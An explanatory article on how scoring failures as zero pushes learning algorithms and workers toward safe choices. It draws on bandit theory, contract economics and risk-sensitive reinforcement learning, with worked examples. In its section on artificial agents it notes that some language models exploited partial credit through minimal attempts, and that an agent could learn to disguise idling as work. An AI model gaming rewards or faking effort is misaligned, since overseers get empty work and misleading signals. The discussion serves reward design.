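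Under this definition, an algorithm that broke ties alphabetically would not count as risk-neutral, even though it ignores risk. More importantly, when the actions have equal average rewards, even a perfectly risk-averse algorithm loses no reward on average by choosing the safe one. The theorem therefore shows a preference for safe actions, but not that this preference lowers the average reward.

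The theorem assumes that ε falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring. A rate of 1/t in round t meets both requirements. The theorem also assumes that an action with a guaranteed payoff has the best available average, and that the payoffs of all other actions are continuous and symmetric. Under these conditions, epsilon-greedy is perfectly risk-averse.

The proof first subtracts a constant from all the payoffs so that the safe action pays exactly 0, which doesn't affect the learner's choices. It then tracks X, the total reward from the risky action so far. When X is positive, the risky action has the higher average, and the learner takes it in nearly every round. When X is negative, the learner takes it only while exploring, with probability ε/2, or about once every 2,000 rounds if ε is 1/1,000. X changes only when the learner takes the risky action, so it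 changes quickly while positive and very slowly while negative.

As time passes, the period since X last crossed zero becomes very long. If X had been positive throughout, it would have made many moves without returning to zero. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1 / √(3.14 × n), which is 5.6% for 100 moves and 0.56% for 10,000. X is therefore almost certainly negative, so the learner is taking the safe action.

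An earlier version of the paper, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), adds that the result holds for a coin flip between +1 and −1. Adding 1 to every payoff turns this into a pass-or-fail task in which failure scores 0, success scores 2 and the safe action scores 1. The theorem therefore covers at least one bet in which failure scores zero, though that bet has even odds.

### Skewed bets and better bets

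Haupt and Narayanan's assumptions don't cover a bet that succeeds 30% of the time, because it is not symmetric, but they also simulate cases outside those assumptions. Each simulation has 100 runs and an exploration rate of 1/t. In one, the safe action gives a reward of 10 and the risky action's reward has an exponential distribution, whose draws are mostly below average and occasionally very high. The paper gives the distribution's rate as 10, which would normally mean an average of 0.1, but it also describes the two actions' rewards as equal on average, which requires an average of 10. In this simulation, the closest of their tests to a bet with rare successes, the learner again chose the safe action most of the time.

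The preference for the safer action also persists when its payoff is uncertain. When the researchers replaced the certain payoff with one drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25, the learner still chose that action significantly more often than alternatives with a wider spread, though no longer exclusively.

Haupt and Narayanan show that when the risky action has the higher average payoff, an epsilon-greedy learner that keeps exploring chooses it with a probability that approaches 1, but this can take a long time. In their simulation, the risky action paid between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, and the safe action paid 0. After 1,000 rounds, the learner still chose the safe action more than half of the time.

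The running example shows why the delay can be so long. Suppose the learner tries each action once, then explores at a rate of 1/t. If its first risky attempt fails, it will make only about three more on average in the first 1,000 rounds. By then, 28% of all learners have never seen the risky action succeed. Halving that proportion takes about a hundred times as many rounds, so it is still 14% after 100,000. A fixed exploration rate of 10% would give nearly every learner a success within 1,000 rounds, but it would also make the learner take the worse action in 5% of rounds for ever, lowering its expected reward by 0.01 per round.

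Haupt and Narayanan are concerned about lending and online recommendations. For example, a lender's algorithm might turn away applicants from a group with more variable repayment records, even if the group repays equally well on average. They raise this as a possibility and present no lending data.

### Correcting the estimates

Their first correction divides each reward by the square root of the learner's probability of choosing that action, which gives more weight to rewards from unlikely actions. This is meant to make X move at the same speed on both sides of zero.

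The effect is easiest to see with a fixed exploration rate of 10% and two actions whose payoffs both average zero. The learner takes the risky action with probability 0.95 when X is positive and 0.05 when X is negative. If the risky payoff has a variance of 1, the variance of X grows each round by the probability of taking the risky action times the square of the weight. In the long run, the probability that X is positive equals the standard deviation of its change per round when X is negative, divided by the sum of the standard deviations for positive and negative X.

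| Weight on each reward | Variance per round, X positive | Variance per round, X negative | Chance that X is positive | Rounds spent on the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19% | 22% |
| 1 / √probability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 / probability | 1.05 | 20 | 81% | 78% |

The weighting in the last row is the standard way to make the estimates unbiased, but it still makes the learner risk-seeking. Haupt and Narayanan's simulation of this case gives the same result. Here X moves fastest when it is negative, so it spends most of its time above zero. The calculation uses only the average and variance of the payoffs, which suggests that a skewed bet with the same average as the safe action would do no better under plain averaging in the long run.

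The theorem on the square-root correction contains a sign error. It sets the exploration rate to t^(1/2 + κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2. This rate is greater than 1 in every round after the first, so it cannot be a probability. The exponent should be −1/2 + κ. In round 100 with κ = 0.01, the rate would be about 10.5 as printed and about 0.105 with the corrected exponent. The appendix of *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* has the negative exponent for a related result, and the simulations in both versions use t^(−0.49).

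The proof of neutrality covers two actions whose rewards both average zero, where one action's reward is certain. In simulations, the correction also worked for two uncertain actions that both averaged 0.5. The correction failed when exploration fell as fast as 1/t. It also failed when the researchers added a third action that always gave a reward of −1, and the learner again favoured the safe action.

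### Optimism about neglected actions

The second correction keeps the averages unchanged and adds a bonus for actions that the learner has rarely tried. The bonus in round t is ρ × √(log t / N), where N is the number of times the learner has taken the action and ρ scales the bonus. An action's bonus grows each round until the learner takes that action again. Haupt and Narayanan show that this bonus makes epsilon-greedy risk-neutral for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough.

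Suppose the learner in the running example has tried each action once and the risky attempt failed. With ρ = 2, it takes the safe action once more, and then the risky action's bonus is large enough for the learner to try it again. With ρ = 0.02, it would take more than 10¹⁷³ rounds for the bonus alone to make up the gap of 0.4. Consistent with this, choices in the simulations were risk-neutral at ρ = 2 and risk-averse at ρ = 0.02.

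The optimal rule for a standard version of this problem is itself optimistic about uncertain actions. It gives each action an index and takes the action with the highest one. Gittins and Wang, in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation*, describe that index as the expected immediate reward plus an upward adjustment for uncertainty. They prove for several kinds of payoff, including success or failure, that if two actions have the same expected reward, the more uncertain one gets the larger adjustment. A risk-neutral learner should therefore look somewhat risk-seeking while it still has something to learn.

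The bonus corrects the learner's choices but does not fully correct its estimates. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analyse UCB1, which always takes the action with the highest sum of average and bonus. When several actions tie for best, the average of each remains too low. The ratio of this bias to the ordinary statistical error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds, so it falls by just 29% between 1,000 rounds and a million. A larger bonus reduces the bias faster but makes the learner spend more rounds on inferior actions.

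### How much depends on the zero

None of these results depends on failures scoring zero. If a failure scored 10, a success 12 and the safe action 10.4, the greedy learner would still drop the risky action after a first failure and end up with the safe action in 80% of cases. The same holds for epsilon-greedy and softmax learners once they have tried every action, because they respond only to differences between scores.

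Learners can abandon the risky action whenever a failure scores less than the safe action, even if it scores above zero. Partial credit of 0.2 for each failure raises the risky action's average to 0.74, but a greedy learner whose first attempt fails still estimates it at 0.2, below the safe action's 0.4, and gives up. The credit helps only learners whose first attempt succeeds, because it now takes eight failures after that success to bring their estimate down to 0.4. The proportion of learners that end up with the safe action falls from 80% to 71%. One or two extra attempts at the start would do more. With three risky attempts before the first comparison, only 34% of learners begin with an estimate below 0.4, even without partial credit.

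The level of the scores does matter if the learner starts with an estimate for actions it has never tried. Many programs set this estimate to zero, which treats an untried action as if it had already failed. In the running example, a greedy learner that chooses at random between equal estimates begins with the safe action half the time. The safe action's reward of 0.4 is higher than the estimate of zero for the risky action, so the learner never tries the risky one. In total, 77% of learners settle on the safe action without seeing the risky one succeed.

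Adding 10 to every score would now change the outcome, because even a failure would exceed the starting estimate of zero. The learner would keep whichever action it took first, and half of all learners would take the risky action for ever. Subtracting 2 from every score would put both actions below the starting estimate, so the learner would try each. A better remedy is to start with a high estimate for the risky action. If the learner counts one imaginary success in the risky action's average and its estimate for the safe action is already correct at 0.4, the proportion of learners that eventually abandon the risky action falls from 80% to 32%.

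Under Haupt and Narayanan's square-root weighting, it also matters where zero falls on the scoring scale. A success worth 2 on an attempt that had a 5% probability counts as 8.9, while a failure counts as zero whatever its weight. If the designer recorded the same outcomes as +1 and −1, the weighting would magnify the failures too. Their theorem avoids this complication by assuming that both actions have an average reward of zero. Rewards of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure meet that assumption only if every attempt fails.

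## Contract models: why failure is paid so little

An employer can have a good reason to pay nothing for failure, even if everyone knows what each project is worth. If the employer sees only results, a worker who tried something difficult and failed looks the same as one who did nothing, so paying for failure would reward both.

Economists call it a hidden-action problem, or moral hazard, when a payer cannot see a worker's effort and so has to base pay on results, which depend partly on luck. In the classic models, the worker chooses only how hard to work. In the models below, the worker also chooses how much risk to take, and the payer usually cannot see that choice either.

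### Payments for failure also reward idleness

Suppose a worker has three options. Idling always fails. A safe project succeeds 90% of the time, and its success is worth 1. A risky project succeeds 30% of the time, and its success is worth 4. Failures are worth nothing, so the three options have average values of 0, 0.9 and 1.2, and the payer wants the worker to choose the risky project.

If the payer gives 1 for any success, the worker earns 0.9 on average from the safe project and 0.3 from the risky one. A payment of w for failure adds 0.1w to the safe project, 0.7w to the risky one and w to idling. When w is below 1, the safe project still pays the most. At 1, all three options pay the same, and above 1, idling pays the most, so no payment for failure can make the risky project the worker's best choice.

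A higher reward for the large success changes this:

| Pay for the large success | Failure payments that make the risky project pay best |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Between 0.5 and 2 |
| 4 | Anything from 0 up to 4 |

These ranges apply when working is no more unpleasant than idling. If the effort on either project is as unpleasant to the worker as losing 0.3 in pay, the range in the middle row shrinks to between 0.5 and 1, and at 0.45 it disappears. When pay matches the worth of each success, as in the last row, the payer can pay nothing for failure.

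Under a general rule of contract theory, the best contract pays more for a result the more strongly that result indicates that the worker did what the payer wanted. Failure is seven times as likely with the risky project as with the safe one, so it is good evidence of risk-taking. But it is also about 1.4 times as likely with idling as with the risky project, so it is evidence of idling too.

### Researchers who set their own rewards

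In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) apply this reasoning to academic research. In their model, the scientific community rewards discoveries with jobs, money and prestige, and wants its members to be as well off as possible.

Each researcher chooses a level of risk, r, and a level of effort, e, both between 0 and 1. With full effort, r is the probability of an unpublishable result, which is worth zero. Riskier projects are less likely to produce a publication, but their publications are worth more on average. Effort improves the chances of a good result but directly reduces the researcher's welfare. Researchers do not mind risk in their science, but they are risk-averse about income because each extra unit of pay adds less to their welfare than the last.

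The community sets a reward schedule that fixes the pay for a result of any value, and a better result never earns less. Total pay cannot exceed a budget that grows with the community's total output. Given the schedule, each researcher chooses the risk and effort that maximise the average utility of their pay minus the disutility of their effort.

If the community could see effort, it would pay everyone who worked as agreed the same amount, whether they succeeded or failed. Nobody's income would depend on luck, so researchers would have no reason to avoid risky projects. This holds even if the community can't see the risks they take. In an earlier version, Gross and Bergstrom (2023) point out that researchers would then have only a weak reason to choose the most productive risk, since one person hardly affects the shared budget. Basing a small part of pay on results would correct this.

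When effort is hidden, paying the same for publications and failures gives nobody a reason to work. The community therefore has to pay more for publications, which discourages risk. It can offset this with very high rewards for major discoveries, but these make incomes more uneven.

The three-option example shows why researchers might reject such a scheme. Suppose working lowers a worker's welfare by 0.4 units and utility is the square root of pay. Work is then worthwhile only if a success brings more utility than a failure, by at least 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for the safe project and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for the risky one. If the workers share out everything they produce while keeping these differences, their average payoff is 0.54 with safe projects and 0.51 with risky ones, so they prefer the safe projects, although the risky ones produce a third more. If effort were visible and pay were equal, the payoffs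 would be 0.55 and 0.70, and the workers would prefer the risky projects.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that, under mild technical conditions, when effort affects only the probability of publication, the community always settles on less risk than would maximise output for the effort researchers put in. In their numerical example, a project is publishable with probability e × (1 − r), and a publication is worth r on average. Output is therefore e × r × (1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when r is 0.5 and e is 1. Effort costs 0.1 × e², utility is again the square root of pay, and the budget equals the output.

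The paper compares the community's scheme with one chosen by an imaginary planner who puts output first and researchers' welfare second. The table shows both schemes and the case where actions are visible. The outputs and the payoff of 0.40 come from the paper, and the remaining figures come from solving its equations.

| Scheme | Risk | Effort | Output | Researcher's payoff | Pay for a failure | Pay for a result worth 1 |
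|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, hidden actions | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Planner, hidden actions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Visible actions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three schemes reward failure to some extent. The planner rewards failure less than the community does, but gets researchers to take more risk by offering higher rewards for major discoveries. If the community raised only its reward for failure, researchers in this example would choose riskier projects but work less.

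The proof does not cover the more realistic case in which effort also makes publications more valuable. In a numerical example of that case, the community again chose too little risk and effort, and output fell to 0.174. Gross and Bergstrom expect the result to hold widely but cannot rule out exceptions.

The model also assumes that all researchers are identical, so one schedule suits everyone. If researchers differed in ability or risk tolerance, they would disagree about the best schedule, and the community would also have to match people to suitable work. The model further assumes that each researcher does a single project. Someone with several projects could make up for a failure with a success elsewhere, which might weaken the pressure towards safe work. The model shows how caution could arise in science, but finding out how common it is would require data on actual research and funding.

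### Paying for exploration over two rounds

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, finds that the best contract sometimes rewards failure. In his model, a worker has two rounds and in each can idle, use a conventional method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success shows that it is probably better than the conventional one. Exploring means trying the new method first, then keeping it after a success or returning to the conventional method after a failure. The worker and the employer are both risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

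In Manso's main example, idling succeeds 25% of the time, the conventional method 50% and the new method 30%, which rises to 70% after a first success. If either method costs the worker 1 unit of effort per round, his formulas give the following total pay under the cheapest contracts:

| Results of the two rounds | Contract for the conventional method | Contract for exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8 | 13.33 |
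| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.67 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.67 |

The contract for the conventional method pays 4 for each success and nothing for failure. The exploration contract pays nothing for a first success alone, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays 0.67 for a first failure, which is 1.4 times as likely under exploration as under the conventional method. Two successes are less likely under exploration (21%, compared with 25%), so a larger reward for them would push the worker towards the conventional method.

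Manso calls exploration radical when an early failure is stronger evidence that the agent explored than two successes are, as in this example. Otherwise, the contract pays nothing for an early failure and encourages exploration through the reward for two successes. In both cases, a failure in the last round earns nothing, because paying for it would only encourage the agent to idle.

The payer can also move the reward for an early failure to the next round. In this example, the contract works equally well if it pays nothing for the first failure and 5.33, instead of 4, for a success that follows it. Every failed attempt then earns zero, but the worker still explores because a failure leads to a better-paid second attempt.

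These contracts are the cheapest way to get exploration, but that doesn't show that the payer should want it. With these probabilities, exploring produces an average of 0.86 successes over two rounds, while the conventional method produces 1. Exploring would have the higher average total by the fifth round at the latest, because a good new method can be used again. It could be worthwhile sooner if colleagues benefited from the discovery.

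The payer has to commit to both rounds in advance. If it can only offer one-round contracts, a reward for early success encourages the conventional method and a reward for early failure encourages idling. In the example, one-round contracts can produce exploration only if the new method takes less than about 28% of the effort of the conventional one. Threatening to fire the worker after a failure discourages idling but also makes the conventional method more attractive.

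Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services. The bank expected 30% of the experiments to fail, but only 10% did in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank might not accept them if they failed too often. Manso also cites a laboratory experiment in which tolerating early failure and rewarding later success encouraged innovation.

Manso's results depend partly on each round having only two possible outcomes. If the new method could produce an unusually large first success, the best contract might reward that success instead of failure. The worker's attitude to risk matters less. Manso reports similar results for risk-averse workers, because the contract depends mainly on how likely each result is under each plan.

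### Reputation and the cost of information

Managers may avoid risky projects even if they don't mind the effort. *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, 1986) explains this by the effect of results on future wages, since results reveal a manager's talent. Suppose other employers would pay a manager 1, and an investment would reveal that the manager is worth either 1.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. Investing leaves the average future wage at 1 but makes the actual wage uncertain, so a risk-averse manager may decline the investment even if it is profitable for the company.

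The company can insure the manager by promising never to pay less than 1. It still has to pay 1.4 if the manager turns out to be talented, because another employer would otherwise pay that much. Economists describe this contract as an option on the manager's human capital, because the wage rises after good news but doesn't fall after bad news. The manager now expects a wage of 1.2 from investing and may want to invest too much. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa show that companies therefore often have to ration the money available for investment. In the 1984 version of the paper, the best rule accepts fewer investments than the company's cost of capital alone would justify.

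Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studies the effort of finding out which projects are good rather than reputation. The company has to motivate an executive both to investigate and to choose well afterwards. Lambert shows that the executive may then take too few risky projects or too many. Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, proves that the same can happen even with a risk-neutral manager whose pay cannot fall below a minimum. To save money, the company pays less for results that are likely when the manager has not investigated. If those are the results of risky choices, the manager becomes too cautious.

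For example, suppose a safe project always yields 1 and a risky one yields either 4 or nothing. Half of the risky projects succeed 50% of the time and the others only 10%. It costs the manager c to find out which kind a risky project is. If pay is proportional to value, a manager who doesn't investigate will take the risky project, since it yields 1.2 on average. The cheapest contract that makes investigation worthwhile pays 3c for the safe result, 10c for a success and nothing for failure. This contract costs the company 4c on average, compared with 5c for proportional pay. But it pays only 3.3 times as much for a success as for a safe result, although a success is worth four times as much. If an investigation found a risky project with a 28% chance of success, the manager would reject it, even though it is worth 1.12 on average.

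The bias reverses if the good risky projects succeed 40% of the time and the bad ones never do. An uninformed manager would then take the safe project, and the cheapest contract pays 2c for a safe result and 10c for a large success. This contract makes the manager too willing to take risks. Failure earns zero in both versions, so the zero payment does not determine the direction of the bias.

The bias can also change over time. In *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking*, Szydlowski (2019) finds that a company dealing with hidden effort over a long period may invest too much at some points and too little at others.

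### Contracts for artificial agents

An artificial agent trained to maximize average reward has no income to protect, so the cause of excessive caution in Gross and Bergstrom's model does not apply to it. If the researchers in their numerical example were risk-neutral, the community could pay each of them the full value of their own result, and the researchers would choose a risk of 0.5 and full effort, as the planner wants. An artificial agent also has no reputation to protect, unless its developers let past results affect later rewards or end its run after a failure.

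Rewards in training are only numbers, so the designer doesn't need to limit them as an employer limits wages. Malcomson points out that pay proportional to value never distorts a risk-neutral manager's decisions, and that companies avoid it only because it can be expensive. A designer who can measure the value of results can therefore make rewards proportional to that value and keep scoring worthless failures as zero.

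It is still hard to tell an honest failure from idleness. If a scoring program checks only the final output, any credit it gives for failure also goes to empty or minimal attempts. An agent can exploit this even if it doesn't dislike work, because giving up may be easier to learn than solving the task, and a penalty for long answers discourages effort, as a dislike of work would. Some language models trained on engineering tasks have exploited partial credit in this way.

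Designers often have an advantage over employers because they can record every step an agent takes. They could check that the agent made a genuine attempt before giving credit for a failure, and the check would not have to be perfect. Suppose that in the three-option example the check accepts every honest failure but also accepts idling with probability q. A payment of w for each accepted failure then adds 0.7w to the expected payoff of the risky project and q × w to that of idling, so it helps the risky project more as long as q is below 0.7. But q may rise during training if the agent learns to make idling look like work. Manso shows that an employer with an imperfect signal of a worker's actions should base pay on both the signal and the results, and rely more on the signal as it becomes more precise.

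## Simulations of risk attitudes and exploration

A designer can train an artificial agent to seek or avoid risk. Simulations show that training an agent to seek risk has limits as a remedy for the caution that scoring failure as zero can cause. They also show that training an agent to be cautious can stop it from learning at all.

### Setting the attitude with one number

The exponential-utility objective is the rule from Shen and colleagues that scores an action by

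(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × reward)).

A positive λ (β in many papers) makes the agent risk-seeking. For small λ, the score is approximately

average + (λ/2) × variance.

Shen and colleagues print this approximation without the factor of one half.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure 0 and the safe action 0.4. The risky action then has an average of 0.30 and a variance of 0.21, so the two actions are equally attractive under the approximation when λ is 0.95. The exact condition is 0.3 × e^λ + 0.7 = e^(0.4λ), which gives a λ of about 0.87, above which the agent takes the risky action. The approximation is too high because it ignores the skew of the payoffs, but a risk-seeking agent values a rare large success more than the variance alone suggests.

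The value of λ matters here only because the safe action scores 0.4, which is between the scores for failure and success, so changing λ would have no effect on a pass-or-fail test.

A risk-seeking agent doesn't necessarily choose better. If failures are truly worth nothing, an agent with a λ above 0.87 gives up a certain 0.40 for an average of 0.30. If each failure is worth 0.2, a λ of 1.2 gives the risky action its true value of 0.44, but it misjudges other actions with the same marks:

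| Chance of success | True value | Value with λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The agent still undervalues the actions that fail most often, where the zero omits the most value.

### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes, so CVaR at 20% is the average of the worst fifth. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) use a betting game to show how far CVaR can differ from the overall average. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. A player who stakes everything each time ends with 268 tokens on average, but has a 74% chance of losing everything. That player's CVaR at 20% is therefore zero, compared with 16 for a player who never bets.

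In the running example, a success is worth 2 and the worst 70% of risky attempts score zero. The risky action's CVaR is therefore zero at every level up to 70%, and it exceeds the safe action's 0.4 only above 87.5%. An agent that considers only the worst half of outcomes would refuse the risky action even if a success were worth 1,000. The designer could change its choice only by raising the score for a failed attempt above 0.4.

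A ceiling on scores can have a similar effect. Mead and colleagues prove that an agent can find a policy with the best possible CVaR by capping every return at a certain level and maximizing the plain average. For a CVaR at 20%, the right cap is the return that separates the worst fifth of that policy's runs from the rest. They propose capping as a training technique, but a scoring scale with a maximum mark also caps returns. In the running example, any cap below 1.33 makes a risk-neutral agent choose the safe action, even though a success is worth 2.

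### Learning the whole spread of returns

Ordinary methods estimate only the average return of an action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, so the designer can apply any attitude to risk afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) first describes how an agent learns the distribution, then how a risk measure turns it into a single number.

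In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the return at any point in the distribution, from the worst outcome (0) to the best (1). For the risky action with a success worth 2, the correct estimate is 0 at every point below 0.7 and 2 at every point above it. The program draws points at random and averages the estimates. The result is the ordinary average of 0.6 if it draws evenly from the whole range, and the CVaR at 50%, which is zero, if it draws only from the bottom half.

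Drawing more often from the top of the distribution makes the agent optimistic. With the most risk-seeking setting that Dabney and colleagues describe, an agent would treat the 30% chance of success as about 84% and value the risky action at 1.67. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same technique to a learned distribution of costs, where averaging only the highest costs makes the agent cautious.

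Dabney and colleagues tried several risk settings on six Atari video games and compared the agents by their average scores. Two risk-averse settings did much better than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, though the more cautious of them lost some performance on Qbert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking setting did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six games. The researchers could not say why caution helped, but suggested that it may keep the agent alive longer, which earns more points in many games. An agent can therefore earn a higher average by being risk-averse during training, even when its designer cares only about the average.

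An agent that learns the distribution of scores still can't recover value that the scores leave out. Suppose two risky actions each score 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise. Failures are actually worth 0.2 for the first action and nothing for the second, so the actions' true values are 0.44 and 0.30. The safe action is worth 0.40, so the agent should prefer the first risky action to it but not the second. However, the agent learns the same distribution for both risky actions, and any rule that uses only this distribution must value them equally, so an optimistic agent accepts both and a cautious one refuses both.

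### Training on the worst episodes

The usual way to train an agent for a high CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, discard all but the worst and adjust the policy to improve those. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can hide every successful strategy from the agent, a problem they call blindness to success.

Their main test is a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32 points. On 20% of runs, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points. This lowers the short path's average return by 6.4 points, which is less than the agent loses from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher average return. The long path has the higher average return over its worst 5% of runs (CVaR at 5%).

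The standard method trained on the worst 20 episodes in each batch of 400. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and at one stage it reached the goal by the long path in up to half of its episodes. But none of those episodes was among the worst 20, so they had no influence on training. After about ten batches, most of the worst episodes were ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the goal, each with a return of −32. The method adjusts the policy in proportion to how far each of the worst episodes falls below the best of them, so learning stopped when their returns were all equal.

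| Training method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
| Worst episodes only | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional, trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The fully trained agent never reached the goal. It avoided the heaviest losses, but a policy with a far better CVaR was available, so the agent was too cautious even by the risk-averse standard its designers had chosen.

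Greenberg and colleagues also prove that escape is unlikely once too many episodes share the same lowest return. If a proportion b of episodes share that return and the method uses the worst fraction α of each batch of N episodes, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most n × e^(−2N(b − α)²). With b at 25%, α at 5% and N at 400, the chance is below one in ten million even over a million steps.

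Scoring every failure as zero creates this situation. In the running example, an agent that takes each action half the time fails in 35% of its attempts. The worst 5% of a large batch will almost certainly all be zeros, so the agent learns nothing from them, not even to switch to the safe action, which has the higher CVaR. If the designer scored failures by how bad they were, the worst attempts would differ and training could continue.

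Greenberg and colleagues propose a two-part solution. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so that the agent can learn from its early successes. Meanwhile, the program makes difficult conditions more common, for example by posting the guard more often. Neither part was enough alone. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent took the risky short path, and with only the difficult conditions, it still overlooked its successes. The combination requires some control over the training environment, which a designer may not have.

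The method also worked in two other simulations. In a driving game, its average cost in the worst 1% of runs was 28% lower than that of either alternative. Standard worst-episode training did worse than risk-neutral training on this measure. In the other simulation, an agent rented servers to handle user requests. The agent trained only on the worst episodes always ran eight servers, while the agent trained with the new method normally ran five and added more during sudden peaks. The new method's average cost was 33% lower than that of the eight-server agent across all runs and 17% lower in the worst 1%.

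More recent work has found other ways to keep learning from successes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, tested a similar maze with batches of only 20 episodes. Standard training, which used only the worst two episodes in each batch, failed again for the same reason. They added a second learning signal based on the return at individual points in the lower part of the distribution. CVaR is the average of these returns, so the goal stays the same, but the agent can learn about them from every episode. It quickly learned the long path in all ten repetitions. Mead and colleagues' capping method also uses every episode and reached high returns in this maze, but it did not settle on the long path every time. Luo and Delage have not proved that their method converges from every starting point.

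### Giving bad episodes extra weight

Emphasizing bad episodes can also make an agent explore more, as long as the good ones still count. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) ranks the episodes in each batch and gives the worse ones more weight. With its main setting, an episode at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th. Training only on the worst 5% would give the rest of the batch no weight.

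As a policy-gradient agent learns, the actions it favours tend to score above average, and each such result makes it vary its actions less. Bad episodes contain more actions with negative advantages, which the agent becomes less likely to repeat. Giving bad episodes more weight causes the extra exploration because it slows this loss of variety and can even reverse it.

Markowitz and colleagues tested this in six simulated environments where a robot moves to targets or pushes objects while avoiding obstacles. In five of them, the agent earned more total reward and had fewer accidents than agents trained with two standard risk-neutral methods. In the sixth, it did so only with a milder weighting. More exploration cannot fully explain these results, because another method they tested varied its actions even more but earned less reward. They suggest that concentrating on bad episodes also helps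 the agent correct its worst mistakes.

This weighting still makes the agent more averse to risk. In the running example with a success worth 2, the main setting has the same effect as lowering the chance of success from 30% to about 15%. The risky action is then worth 0.31, so the agent should learn to prefer the safe one. With the milder setting, the risky action is worth 0.44 and remains the better choice. The robots in these tests had continuous controls, such as the strength of a push, and Markowitz and colleagues left tests of choices between separate actions to future work.

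### Estimates that are too high or too low

An agent's estimates can encourage or discourage exploration even if the agent has no deliberate attitude to risk. Q-learning, a common method for tasks with several steps, values an action by adding its immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the actions available next. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so Q-learning tends to overestimate. This bias is the opposite of the hot stove effect, in which learners underestimate actions they have stopped trying.

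In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested when this bias helps. Their agent chose between an exit worth zero and a second location with eight actions. The rewards for these actions all had the same average and varied by up to 1 on either side of it. The description of the test gives this average as +1 or −1, but the graph of the results gives +0.1 or −0.1, which is consistent with the optimal policies it reports.

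When the average was positive, overestimation drew the agent to the uncertain location, and Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Double Q-learning, a variant that tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When the average was negative, both methods found the best policy, but double Q-learning was faster because it spent less time at the uncertain location. Overestimation therefore helps when the uncertain option is good and hurts when it is bad. All the agents also took a random action 10% of the time, and this kind of exploration creates a separate bias towards safe actions.

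Lan and colleagues propose a method that lets the designer adjust the bias. It keeps several separate estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then uses the highest of these. Suppose eight actions are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 1 in either direction. Their formula gives an average error of +0.78 with one estimate per action, +0.40 with two, −0.06 with four and −0.44 with eight.

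They also tested a task in which a car has to climb a hill in as few steps as possible. The reward for each step averaged −1, with random noise added. Their method did about as well as the others when there was little noise, and was much more stable when there was more. At the highest noise level, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. In seven simple games, their method did as well as or better than the alternatives. In two of these, keeping more estimates slowed early learning but improved the final results, so a pessimistic bias doesn't always harm exploration.

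### When nearly every attempt scores zero

Attitudes to risk and biased estimates do little to help an agent that has never succeeded. Suppose the agent can take the safe reward of 0.4 or enter a chain of ten choices, each between a right and a wrong option. It receives 2 if all ten are right and zero otherwise. An agent that chooses at random needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average to succeed. Each extra choice doubles that number, so a chain of 20 choices would take about a million attempts.

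Until the agent first completes the chain, every attempt at it scores zero, so the agent can't tell an attempt with nine right choices from one with none. It can tell only that the safe action scores more. An agent that chooses at random scores an average of 2/1,024, or about 0.002, on the chain, so an agent with no skill is correct to avoid it. But an agent that learned the right choices would score 2 every time. The chain becomes the better option once the agent gets each choice right more than 85% of the time, and an agent that avoids the chain never gets the practice it needs to reach that level.

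Partial credit would make the search much faster. If each attempt ended at the first wrong choice and the reward depended on how far the agent got, the agent could correct one choice at a time. About five of its ten first guesses would be wrong, and each wrong guess would cause one failed attempt, so on average it would succeed on the sixth attempt.

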